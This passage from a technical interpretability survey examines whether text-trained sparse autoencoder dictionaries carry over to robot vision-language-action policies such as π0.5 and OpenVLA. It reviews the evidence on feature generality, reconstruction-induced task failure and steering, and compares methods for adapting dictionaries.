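$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the correction can act along only a few directions. They also wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", to make the robot data more like the data Gemma 3 had already been trained on.

The model seems to have kept its knowledge because the training was light. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the digits in the movements with ten rarely used tokens, the model still scored 45.9 on MMMU and 74.1 on AI2D. But writing the movements as text did help the robot apply that knowledge. When asked to pick up the object above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with movements written as text and 30% with the rarely used tokens.

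However, one round of planning typically took 6.1 seconds, far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. OpenVLA, which had much more robot data, also did better on the simplest tasks.

### Which policies have a matching dictionary?

A stronger test needs a policy whose original language model has a public dictionary. Gemma 2B, the first-generation model with 2 billion parameters, is easy to confuse with the second-generation Gemma 2 2B.

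| Policy | Language model in the backbone | Public text-trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Llama 2 7B | None in the four large suites |
| π0 and π0.5 | Gemma 2B (first generation), by way of PaliGemma | A smaller release covering some layers |
| Magma | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Layer 25 |
| π0.7 | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 |
| VLM2VLA | Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | Gemma Scope 2 |

None of these policies contains Gemma 2, so the original Gemma Scope, which many of the text and image experiments used, doesn't fit any of them. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1, so it doesn't fit Magma either. Qwen-Scope would fit a policy built on Qwen3-1.7B but not one built on a Qwen2.5 model.

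π0 offers a way to separate the effect of images from the effect of actions. Chen and colleagues used the smaller Gemma 2B release in their test of LLaVA-Gemma, and Guruprasad and colleagues have already shown how to run text through π0's backbone. Someone could run the same web pages through Gemma 2B, PaliGemma and π0, and measure the old dictionary's reconstruction error and the agreement of its features at each stage. Any extra damage between PaliGemma and π0 would come from robot training.

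Image training could break the dictionary before π0 learns any actions, since chat training alone broke an SAE for Gemma 2B. We would then learn little from the π0 results about the effect of training on actions. VLM2VLA is a safer choice because its training changed the weights only slightly and Gemma Scope 2 covers its starting model. If a text-trained dictionary failed even on VLM2VLA, it would be unlikely to work on a policy with heavier robot training.

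## What do dictionaries trained on robot policies show?

The studies that trained new SAEs on robot policies don't test reuse directly, because none compares its dictionary with a text-trained one for the same backbone. But they show which features a policy uses as it runs, which a text-trained dictionary would need to contain, and how much reconstruction error a robot can tolerate.

### What do the features respond to?

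Swann and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on OpenVLA and on two published versions of π0.5. One was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The other was fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of recordings of real robot arms in many places. Each SAE for π0.5's backbone had only 2,048 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream, because larger dictionaries had far more inactive features.

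Before training the dictionaries, they averaged all the tokens at each time step, including π0.5's 768 image tokens, into a single vector. Each feature therefore describes a moment in a task rather than a word or a patch of an image.

Most features made sense to a person. Swann and colleagues looked at 120 of them, chosen at random, and could tell what 95 responded to. Usually this was one recorded episode or a few very similar ones, and they call such features memorised. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes. These are four general features from layer 5 of the LIBERO version's backbone:

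- Feature 128 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp.
- Feature 1129 is active when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down.
- Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries the object, and more strongly as it nears the destination.
- Feature 445 is active near the end of a task, mostly during the last placement.

A text-trained dictionary may well have features for the words "grasp" and "carry". It is unknown whether these point in the same directions as features 1129 and 1902.

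### How many features are general?

To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues computed four numbers for each one: the share of episodes in which it is active ($c$), the average number of separate bursts in those episodes ($o$), its average peak strength ($a$) and the average length of a burst as a share of the episode ($\ell$). They labeled 30 features by hand, half of them general and half memorised, and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO it is

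$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A separate fit for DROID gave

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-1.78 + 0.74\,o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,a - 1.04\,\ell)$$

| Policy and tuning data | Layers | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
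| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, part of LIBERO | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

These shares depend heavily on the formula. Feature 1939 in the LIBERO version is active at the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. It has one burst per episode, so the LIBERO formula gives it a probability of only 0.27. Even a feature that burst briefly once in every episode would score about 0.38, unless it activated unusually strongly.

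Under the DROID formula, feature 1939 would have a probability of 0.64 and count as general. Swann and colleagues had a reason to fit the two separately, because being active in most episodes is stronger evidence that a feature is general when the episodes are varied. But DROID's higher share of general features could then come partly from the formula. More varied data may still produce a larger share of general features, but we can't tell from the table how much larger.

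Features for specific concepts also get a low probability of being general. One DROID feature is active when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid belongs to a metal pot or a paper cup. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in many others where the robot had to lift one. Its probability is only 0.18 because few episodes involve lids and the feature stays active for a long time. Swann and colleagues cite this feature and the starting-position feature as evidence that their count of general features is too low.

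This bias matters more for reuse than the exact percentages. Text-trained dictionaries contain many features for specific concepts, such as lids. Even if a lid feature came through robot training unchanged, it would probably count as memorised, so a low share of general features doesn't show that the old concepts are gone. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures, plus three others, to classify features in VLAs and in policies that also predict what will happen next, so it may have some of the same bias.

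### Does the memorisation come from the model or the data?

The LIBERO recordings cover 40 tasks in only about 20 scenes, and averaging the tokens left 273,465 vectors for training the SAE. The smallest SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used about 18 times as many training tokens, and few of its features matched those of an SAE trained on more data.

With so few scenes, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by learning features for each scene, regardless of what the policy has learned. The same recordings might produce "memorised" features even in a model never trained on robot actions.

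Swann and colleagues trained an SAE on SigLIP, the vision encoder, as it was before any robot training. Its features were active much more of the time than those in π0.5 and lacked the bursts around events such as grasps. They conclude that the features in π0.5 emerged during robot training. But SigLIP is only the part of the model that feeds images to the backbone. A fairer comparison would run the same recordings through PaliGemma, which has the same backbone before robot training. Without that comparison, some features could have come from image training or the backbone's original text training.

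Other evidence suggests that the policy itself has memorised a good deal. Grant, Zhao and Wang's *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cites a test in which π0.5's success rate on LIBERO fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when the objects were moved. A policy that had learned a general skill should cope better with the change.

Swann and colleagues also tested whether the training method matters. During ordinary fine-tuning on DROID, the median probability of a feature being general fell slightly, from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation, which shields the backbone from the action expert's training signal, the median was 0.206. The higher figure is encouraging, but these differences are tiny and only one checkpoint was insulated. The two π0.5 versions in the table had also been tuned with insulation, and most of their features still scored as memorised.

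### Can a robot work from a dictionary's reconstructions?

Jin and colleagues found that replacing a robot policy's activations with a nearly perfect SAE reconstruction can leave the robot unable to do its tasks. They trained SAEs on individual token activations from OpenVLA and π0.5, then made the replacement at one layer while the robot attempted LIBERO tasks.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Explained variance | Features ever active | Success without SAE | Hooked success rate |
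|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 99.7% | 40.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

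When the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at layer 16 of OpenVLA, the robot never succeeds, even though the SAE explains 99.9% of the variance. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, the SAE explains only 95.9%, but the robot does as well with the reconstructions as without them. So researchers can't use explained variance to judge whether a dictionary preserves what a policy needs.

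The share of features that are ever active doesn't predict success either. The OpenVLA dictionaries have 32,768 features each. At layer 16 only about 1,000 of them are ever active, but the layer 0 dictionary uses nearly all of its features and fails just as badly.

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still make large errors in the part that affects the robot's next action. If that part is only 1% of the total variance, an SAE that explains 99.9% of the total could still miss a tenth of that part.

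Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to OpenVLA's discrete action tokens. A small error in the activations can change which of the 256 bins the model picks for a token. Each token also influences the next, and each movement influences the next camera image. The failed robots typically ended up barely moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept the robot still.

OpenVLA treats the bins as separate words, so its second most likely bin may not be next to its most likely one. Choosing a neighbouring bin changes a movement by only 0.4% of its usual range, which seems too little to stop a robot, but a more distant bin would change it more. π0.5 has no jumps between bins because its action expert outputs continuous motion.

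Grant, Zhao and Wang compared two models that share a Llama 2 backbone. They found the same failure in the original OpenVLA, where reconstructions gave 0% success at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which unlike the original outputs continuous movements, averaged 80.1% success with reconstructions and 95.4% without them.

This supports Jin and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bins, because OpenVLA-OFT also computes eight steps of movement at once, so an error in one action token can't affect the next in the same way. OpenVLA-OFT still lost 15 points, so reconstruction error can also harm a policy that uses continuous actions.

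### Is π0.5 really so robust?

Some of π0.5's apparent robustness comes from where the SAE was inserted. The action expert reads the backbone through keys and values, which each backbone layer computes from the previous layer's output. A change to one layer's output can therefore reach the expert only through later layers. Only one layer comes after layer 16, so even a bad reconstruction there might do little harm.

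When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at layer 0 of the backbone, success fell by between 16 and 90 points, depending on the set of tasks. The same test at layer 16 had no clear effect. The high success rates with reconstructions are therefore good evidence that the SAE works at layer 0, but weak evidence that it works at layer 16.

The explained variance for the backbone is also inflated. π0.5 has slots for three cameras, but these tasks use only two, and the SAEs were also trained on the empty slot and text padding. Counting only the tokens the model attends to, explained variance ranged from 85.2% to 99.5% across layers.

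Not all SAEs for the action expert work as well as those of Jin and colleagues. Grant, Zhao and Wang measured an average success rate of 81.3% with SAE reconstructions and 89.9% without them across the action expert's 18 layers. The number of features allowed per token made a large difference. In tests at two layers, the policy succeeded 45% of the time with 32 active features per token, compared with 88% when untouched. With 128 features, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 86% when untouched.

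Public text-trained dictionaries have a sparsity chosen for text. If robot control depends on weaker features that these dictionaries drop, they could fail even if all their directions are correct.

### What happens when tokens are averaged?

Averaging tokens, as Swann and colleagues did, makes SAEs cheaper to train but can destroy the information needed for movement. Grant, Zhao and Wang compared ordinary SAEs with ones that average the tokens and write the same reconstruction back to every position. Their current results for the five policies that take instructions are:

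| Policy or part | Success without SAE | Each token separately | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 action module | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5's action expert uses a separate token for each of 50 future movements. Making these tokens identical should obviously hurt, and the success rate falls almost to zero. The other policies are harder to interpret. In the first version of the paper, both kinds of SAE kept more than 90% of X-VLA's performance, whereas the current version reports a large loss for SAEs that treat each token separately.

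The current version also limits the claim about averaging. The collapse occurs when the averaged reconstruction replaces the activation. Adding the SAE's change to the original activation instead raised success in single test settings from 0% to 73% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% for GR00T and from 3% to 100% for X-VLA. The current version doesn't have this result for π0.5.

The starting values for GR00T and X-VLA are hard to reconcile with the averages above 80% in the table. If those averages came from the gentler method, the policies may differ less than they seem to.

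Public text-trained dictionaries process each token separately, so this problem wouldn't affect them. But that difference makes their features hard to compare with Swann and colleagues', because a feature found in the average of several hundred image tokens and a few words may have no counterpart in a dictionary trained on single tokens.

### Which features control the robot?

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two of the general features from layer 5. When they added the direction of feature 128, the robot moved above the object and hovered there without picking it up. When they added the direction of feature 1902, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the expected effect in all three tasks they tried. However, many other features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

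To choose which features to remove, Jin and colleagues looked for turning points in the path of the robot's hand, grouped similar moments and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. In the last layer of OpenVLA, removing one of the top five features lowered success by 19 points on average, while removing random active features had no effect. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single top feature usually stopped the robot from succeeding at all. In π0.5's backbone, the average drop in success was never more than three points.

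These features don't seem to be tied to particular tasks. Jin and colleagues chose features for one task and suppressed them during another. Success fell by about as much as it did on the original task, both in OpenVLA (17.3 and 17.8 points) and in π0.5's action expert (26.9 and 24.0 points). If the features only replayed memorised episodes, suppressing them should have hurt their own task more. The features that most affect a policy may therefore be more general than the typical feature in its dictionary.

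It is less clear that an SAE is needed to find them. Jin and colleagues made changes of equal size in the last layer of the action expert. Suppressing an SAE feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%, while a direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler method, lowered it to 79.5%, and a random direction to 89.0%. In OpenVLA, none of the directions had a clear effect at that strength.

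The small effects in π0.5's backbone are a problem for reusing a text-trained dictionary, because the backbone is the only part of the policy the dictionary could fit. If removing a text feature there changed nothing, the dictionary might be wrong, or it might be right but the model might not depend on any one feature.

### Where does the instruction go?

The words of the instruction are the most natural place to apply a text-trained dictionary, but only if the policy uses them. π0.5 evidently depends heavily on its instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that share one scene, the current version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports 5.8% success with an empty instruction. The first version reported 80.0% with an empty instruction and 83.3% with the correct one, which suggested that π0.5 mostly ignores its instructions.

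Grant, Zhao and Wang then found where π0.5 reads the goal. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and tried to restore the goal by changing the filler tokens' activations in the backbone. They added the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler.

| Change at layer 2 of the backbone | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Filler, no change | 12 of 150 |
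| Filler plus the goal's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| The real instruction | 139 of 150 |

The policy completed 74 of 150 tasks when the full direction for the right task was added at layer 5, and 64 when the direction was built from only 32 SAE features. Directions for other tasks didn't work, and neither did adding the right direction at layers 9 and 13, which the team had tried first. The backbone therefore seems to use the goal in its early layers.

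This also suggests why removing one feature has so little effect. If dozens of features represent the goal together, the rest can make up for a missing one.

The 32 features came from an SAE trained on the policy. Building the same direction from a text-trained dictionary would directly test whether that dictionary can be reused. The test would be fairly favourable to reuse, because the edited tokens are words in an early layer. Even if the steering worked, it would not test whether the feature labels are correct, and the same is true of Khan and colleagues' experiment.

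Amplifying directions that seem related to a word doesn't always produce the matching behaviour. Jin and colleagues tried Häon and colleagues' method on a real robot that had learned to approach red or yellow chips. They chose six feed-forward vectors related to each colour from the backbone and amplified them while telling the robot only to "approach the chips". The robot didn't consistently go to the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

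### Can the features predict failure?

A dictionary could be useful for monitoring a robot even if adjusting its features is a poor way to control the robot. Jin and colleagues averaged the strength of each OpenVLA feature over each attempt at a task, then trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the attempt had succeeded. They compared it with a classifier trained on the raw activations and one given only the task the robot was doing. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 0.5.

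| LIBERO tasks | SAE features | Raw activations | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.794 | 0.976 | 0.550 |
| Object | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.636 |
| Goal | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.627 |
| Long tasks | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.538 |

The SAE features contain a lot of information about success, but less than the raw activations do. Smith and colleagues found a similar gap for harmful requests. The raw activations are therefore the better choice for an alarm alone, but the features might help explain why the alarm went off if their labels are right.

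These classifiers also used data from the whole attempt. Robots that fail a task often stall until time runs out, and a classifier could learn to recognise the stall. That is much easier than warning an operator before anything has gone wrong.

Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns when a policy relies on memorised features, but they didn't build one. Grant, Zhao and Wang propose two rules for locating faults in policies with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the backbone. They base these rules on failures they caused by swapping activations between tasks, so the rules may not hold for natural failures.

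Simpler linear methods also work for reading and steering. Buurmeijer, Alonso and colleagues (2026) used linear probes instead of SAEs in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. According to Swann and colleagues, Buurmeijer's team could reliably steer a running policy's outputs with small linear changes. But a dictionary may not have a feature for everything a probe can read from the activations. The information may be spread over many features or lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

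### What would a text-trained dictionary need to cover?

Some features in robot policies look like ones a text-trained dictionary could contain. In a smaller experiment, Swann and colleagues kept the instruction's words separate and averaged only the image tokens from each camera. One feature was active on the nouns in the instruction but never on the verbs or the images. Another was active on the word "pot" and on images of pots and lids. The first feature could plausibly have come from text alone, but the second requires the directions for the word and the images to match.

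Most of the general features respond to events, which a dictionary trained on the text-only model is less likely to cover. Text describes grasping and carrying, but the old dictionary probably has no feature for whether a gripper is directly above a bowl or for the exact distance to a carrot.

A dictionary trained on a robot policy can also fail when the scene or robot changes. Grant, Zhao and Wang trained SAEs on X-VLA's activations from LIBERO and applied them to the model's activations with WidowX, a different simulated robot arm. At the first layer, explained variance fell from 99% to 34%, and by the middle layers the SAEs did no better than always outputting the average activation. If the two sets of activations came from separately tuned versions of X-VLA, differences in weights may explain part of the drop. Either way, if a text-trained dictionary failed on one robot, its training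 on text might not be the reason.

Early and middle layers again seem the safest place to try a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only model. On the same images, the average activations of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT had a cosine similarity above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, but 0.917 to 0.938 in the last layer. Both models had already learned robot actions, so this comparison covers only what the later tuning changed. The average can also stay the same while individual features change direction.

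Matching a new dictionary's features to those of a text-trained one would be difficult because, as in language models, SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different features. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on the same policy with different seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two SAEs. To avoid this problem, someone could insert the public Gemma 2B dictionary into an early layer of π0.5's backbone and measure how often the robot still completes its tasks (the hooked success rate). Jin and colleagues' SAEs provide the benchmark, with 96.5% success at both layer 0 and layer 5.

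## When does a dictionary need adapting, and which method works?

If the public Gemma 2B dictionary failed in π0.5, a researcher could repair it, add to it or replace it. The known methods come from work on language models, vision-language models and image models. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on a text-trained dictionary in a VLA, so we can only infer how well they would work there. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing effort.

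| Method | New data in published tests | What happens to the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the dictionary unchanged | None | They need checking on the new inputs |
| Realign the decoder | About 2,000 activations | Features activate as before, but their effects can change |
| Add a small SAE for what the old one misses | 1 billion tokens | Old features stay the same, and new ones need labels |
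| Map the dictionary through an affine fit | The same text, run through both models | They carry over only where the map is accurate |
| Continue training the dictionary | From 5 million to 1 billion tokens | Every feature that moved needs rechecking |
| Train a new dictionary | 50 million tokens for medical text | They no longer apply |

Reusing a dictionary unchanged is a sensible default for text tokens when the model's weights have changed only a little, since most dictionaries still worked fairly well after chat training. It is a poor default for image tokens in early layers.

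### Realigning the decoder

Lim and colleagues designed a repair that narrows the faithfulness gap without training. It keeps the encoder unchanged and recalculates the decoder in two steps.

The first step turns the whole dictionary. Let $U_{\text{dict}}$ hold the dictionary's top $r$ directions and $U_{\text{new}}$ the $r$ directions with the most energy in the new activations. The turned dictionary is

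$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\text{new}}\,T\,U_{\text{dict}}^{\top}\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

From right to left, this expression takes each feature's coordinates in the old subspace, rotates them by $T$, and maps them into the new subspace. A standard formula gives the $T$ that moves the dictionary least. Any part of a feature outside the old subspace's $r$ dimensions is lost.

The second step fits the decoder to examples. The encoder has already fixed the feature strengths $f_i$ for each activation $x_i$, so finding the best decoder is a regression:

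$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - W f_i - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert (I-P_{\text{new}})W\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W-\widetilde{W}\rVert_F^2$$

The penalties discourage directions that leave the new subspace or stray far from the first step's result. A feature that is inactive in every example keeps its direction from the first step, so the repair rotates even features that the examples contain no information about.

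Lim and colleagues compared the repair with other methods on the three kinds of shifted text described earlier. The table shows how much the next-token loss changed when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation, so a smaller change is better.

| Model and text | Unchanged | Continued training | New SAE | Added SAE | Realigned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web pages | 0.0185 | 0.0015 | 0.0375 | 0.0120 | 0.0011 |
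| GPT-2, company filings | 0.0089 | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 0.0098 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 0.0406 | 0.0218 | 0.0300 | 0.0448 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web pages | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0211 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia-1.4B, company filings | 0.0170 | 0.0131 | 0.0261 | 0.0152 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, hallucination prompts | 0.0252 | 0.0174 | 0.0209 | 0.0166 | 0.0163 |

The realigned decoder ranks first in every row. Realigning took half a second for GPT-2 and three seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Training a new SAE for Pythia took about four hours. On Llama 3.1 8B with a public Llama Scope dictionary, realigning took 30 seconds and reduced the loss change from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Continued training reduced it to 0.0609 and took nearly five and a half hours.

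Two problems make these scores less reliable. In three of the six rows, a new SAE trained on the right kind of text did worse than the unmodified old one, so the new SAEs were probably weak baselines. The results are also noisy. With a GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts, the loss change was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. More data shouldn't make a repair eight times worse, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods may mean little.

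Some of the gain from realignment is also unrelated to shift. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important features and measured how far the predicted token's score fell. For the Pythia SAE, realignment increased this drop from 1.54 to 1.68 on newer web pages, but also from 1.44 to 1.51 on held-out text of the kind the SAE had trained on.

The two-step account doesn't describe most of the SAE results either. Lim and colleagues chose settings separately for each model and kind of text, and in four of the six SAE cases they used only the first step. With GPT-2 they kept 512 of the 768 dimensions, so this "rotation" left most of the space available.

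For robot policies, the main limitation of realignment is that it leaves the encoder frozen. If a concept's direction has rotated so far that its feature falls below the activation threshold, changing the decoder cannot reactivate the feature. Realignment therefore suits a dictionary that still detects the right concepts but reconstructs them poorly.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a trained version of the same idea for image generators. This version also keeps the encoder fixed and updates only the decoder. In some experiments, the update uses at most 900 stored activations for each position in the model.

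### Adding features for what the old dictionary misses

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the old SAE as it is and train a second, much smaller one on its mistakes. The small SAE receives the same activation $x$, but its target is the error $x-\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{add}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{add}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{add}}\right), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

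Its decoder has no bias term, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active. In the main experiments it had 1,024 features, used about five per token and was trained on a billion tokens from one domain.

On Qwen2.5 7B, explained variance rose from 57% to 72% for chemistry texts and from 46% to 73% for Russian. The added features were also slightly easier to label than the old ones. For example, one responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the nearest features in the old dictionary responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

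The most useful part of the study compares five ways to handle speeches from UN debates. Each method that needs training gets the same amount.

| Method | Explained variance, general text | Active features | Explained variance, UN debates | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
| Separate small SAE | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| 1,024 new features inside the old SAE | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
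| The 1,024 most changed features, copied from a fine-tuned SAE | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| Continued training of the whole SAE | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Continued training fits the speeches best by a wide margin, but the dictionary then no longer describes general text well. This matters even if a robot policy never has to read a web page, because the old labels came from such pages, and many of the features behind those labels have probably changed.

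Adding the new features to the old SAE works almost as well as keeping them in a separate one, and explained slightly more variance on chemistry and Russian. A separate SAE has the practical advantage of being removable. Koriagin and colleagues also ran three separate SAEs at once, for chemistry, Russian and UN debates, and explained variance on the debates fell only from 77.4% to 77.0%.

An added SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. Lim and colleagues trained their added SAE on 100 million, which may explain why it did worse than the unchanged one in two rows of their table.

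The number of image tokens grows faster than the variety of the images. At 576 tokens per picture, a billion tokens would take about 1.7 million pictures. The LIBERO recordings that Swann and colleagues used contain roughly 140 million image tokens from the two working cameras, but they show only about 20 scenes.

### Carrying a dictionary across with an affine map

If further training rotated all of a model's directions in roughly the same way, one affine map could adapt the whole dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied such maps in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, but between small and large models of the same family, not between one model before and after further training.

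They ran the same text through both models and fitted two affine maps, one in each direction. Let $x$ be an activation in the new model, $P_{\downarrow}x+b_{\downarrow}$ its estimated counterpart in the old one, and $P_{\uparrow}$ and $b_{\uparrow}$ the map back. Applying the first map, then the old SAE, then the second map is the same as using a single new SAE with these weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}b_{\downarrow}+b_{\text{enc}}$$

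$$W'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}b_{\text{dec}}+b_{\uparrow}$$

Unlike realignment, this also repairs the encoder. But without further training, an SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B performed poorly, leaving as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the transferred features can't cover the larger model's space. A backbone keeps the same number of dimensions through image and robot training, so it wouldn't have this problem.

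The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In a pair of small Pythia models, starting from it took 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance than starting from random weights, even including the computation used for the maps.

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into structural ones, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features, which are mostly what someone studying a robot wants, tended to transfer either well or badly.

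The method also needs matched pairs of activations, which are easy to get for text by running the same sentence through Gemma 2B and π0.5's backbone. Gemma 2B can't process images without a borrowed projector, so there are no matched pairs for them. A map fitted on text could make the dictionary work for the words of an instruction but still be wrong for the image tokens next to them.

### Continuing training or starting again

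Continued training reuses the most of the original dictionary and requires the least commitment from a researcher. It needed little data for Mistral's chat model, and Naghashyar and colleagues found that in LLaVA-MORE it beat starting from random weights. Given the UN debates result, mixing the original kind of text into the training data seems wise. But none of the several mixtures Koriagin and colleagues tried balanced old and new text as well as a separate small SAE did.

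A new dictionary can best describe a narrow domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). At the same size and sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance in medical text than Gemma Scope did. Some of their features were specifically clinical, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. The Gemma Scope features that the paper lists for medical text include ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

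This shows what a limited number of features can do when they don't also have to cover the rest of the web. It doesn't show that starting from random weights is necessary, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't try continuing to train Gemma Scope on the same text. They also used only 50 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that another run with so few tokens might find many different features.

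They offer a useful diagnostic, which is to fit a linear map from each activation to the SAE's reconstruction error. If the map predicts much of the error, the dictionary is probably missing directions that more features could capture. On medical text, the map predicted more of Gemma Scope's error than of the medical SAEs' error. Predictable error on a robot's image tokens would be a reason to try adding a small SAE before anything that takes more compute.

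Robot studies have so far used much less data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained more than 520 SAEs, each with 100 passes over 500,000 activations, a hundredth of the medical figure. Repeated passes improve the fit to those activations but add no new scenes.

### A better fit can hide a wrong label

If the encoder stays fixed, a given activation switches on the same features at the same strengths as before the repair, but those features may no longer mean what they used to. Dorrell's beach feature, which became active on deep indentation in computer code, would still be active there after realignment. The regression would then turn its decoder direction towards whatever helps to reconstruct indentation. The error would fall, but the feature would still be labelled "beaches", which would be wrong about both what activates it and what its decoder direction represents.

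An example from Lim and colleagues shows how much a new decoder can change the effect of features on a model's output. They took three transcoder features that were active on a GPT-2 prompt whose next word was "American". With the old decoder, the features together pushed the model away from nationality words by 0.55 on their scale. With the new decoder, the same features at the same strengths pushed the model towards them by 1.39. This was an improvement, but a researcher who had labeled the features by the words they promote would have had to relabel them.

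They also ran a fairer check, using only the old dictionary to pick nine features for nationalities, first names and professions, then comparing the features' effects on new prompts. The direction of the effect stayed the same in 93–96% of cases. This is reassuring, but only for nine GPT-2 features that were chosen because they already had clear effects.

Training the encoder can restore a feature that had stopped activating, but it has the opposite drawback, because it can also make an old index represent something new. Adding a separate small SAE avoids both problems for the old features by leaving their detectors and directions unchanged, so it can't correct a feature that was already responding to the wrong thing.

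### Training the model to keep its old features

Instead of adapting the dictionary, developers could train the model so that its dictionary keeps working. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vision encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder to classify ImageNet photographs. For each picture they compared the fine-tuned activation with the original one. If $\Delta x$ is the change in the activation and $\Delta f$ the change in feature strengths, their method, SAE-FT, minimises

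$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\lVert \Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{inactive}} |f_i|$$

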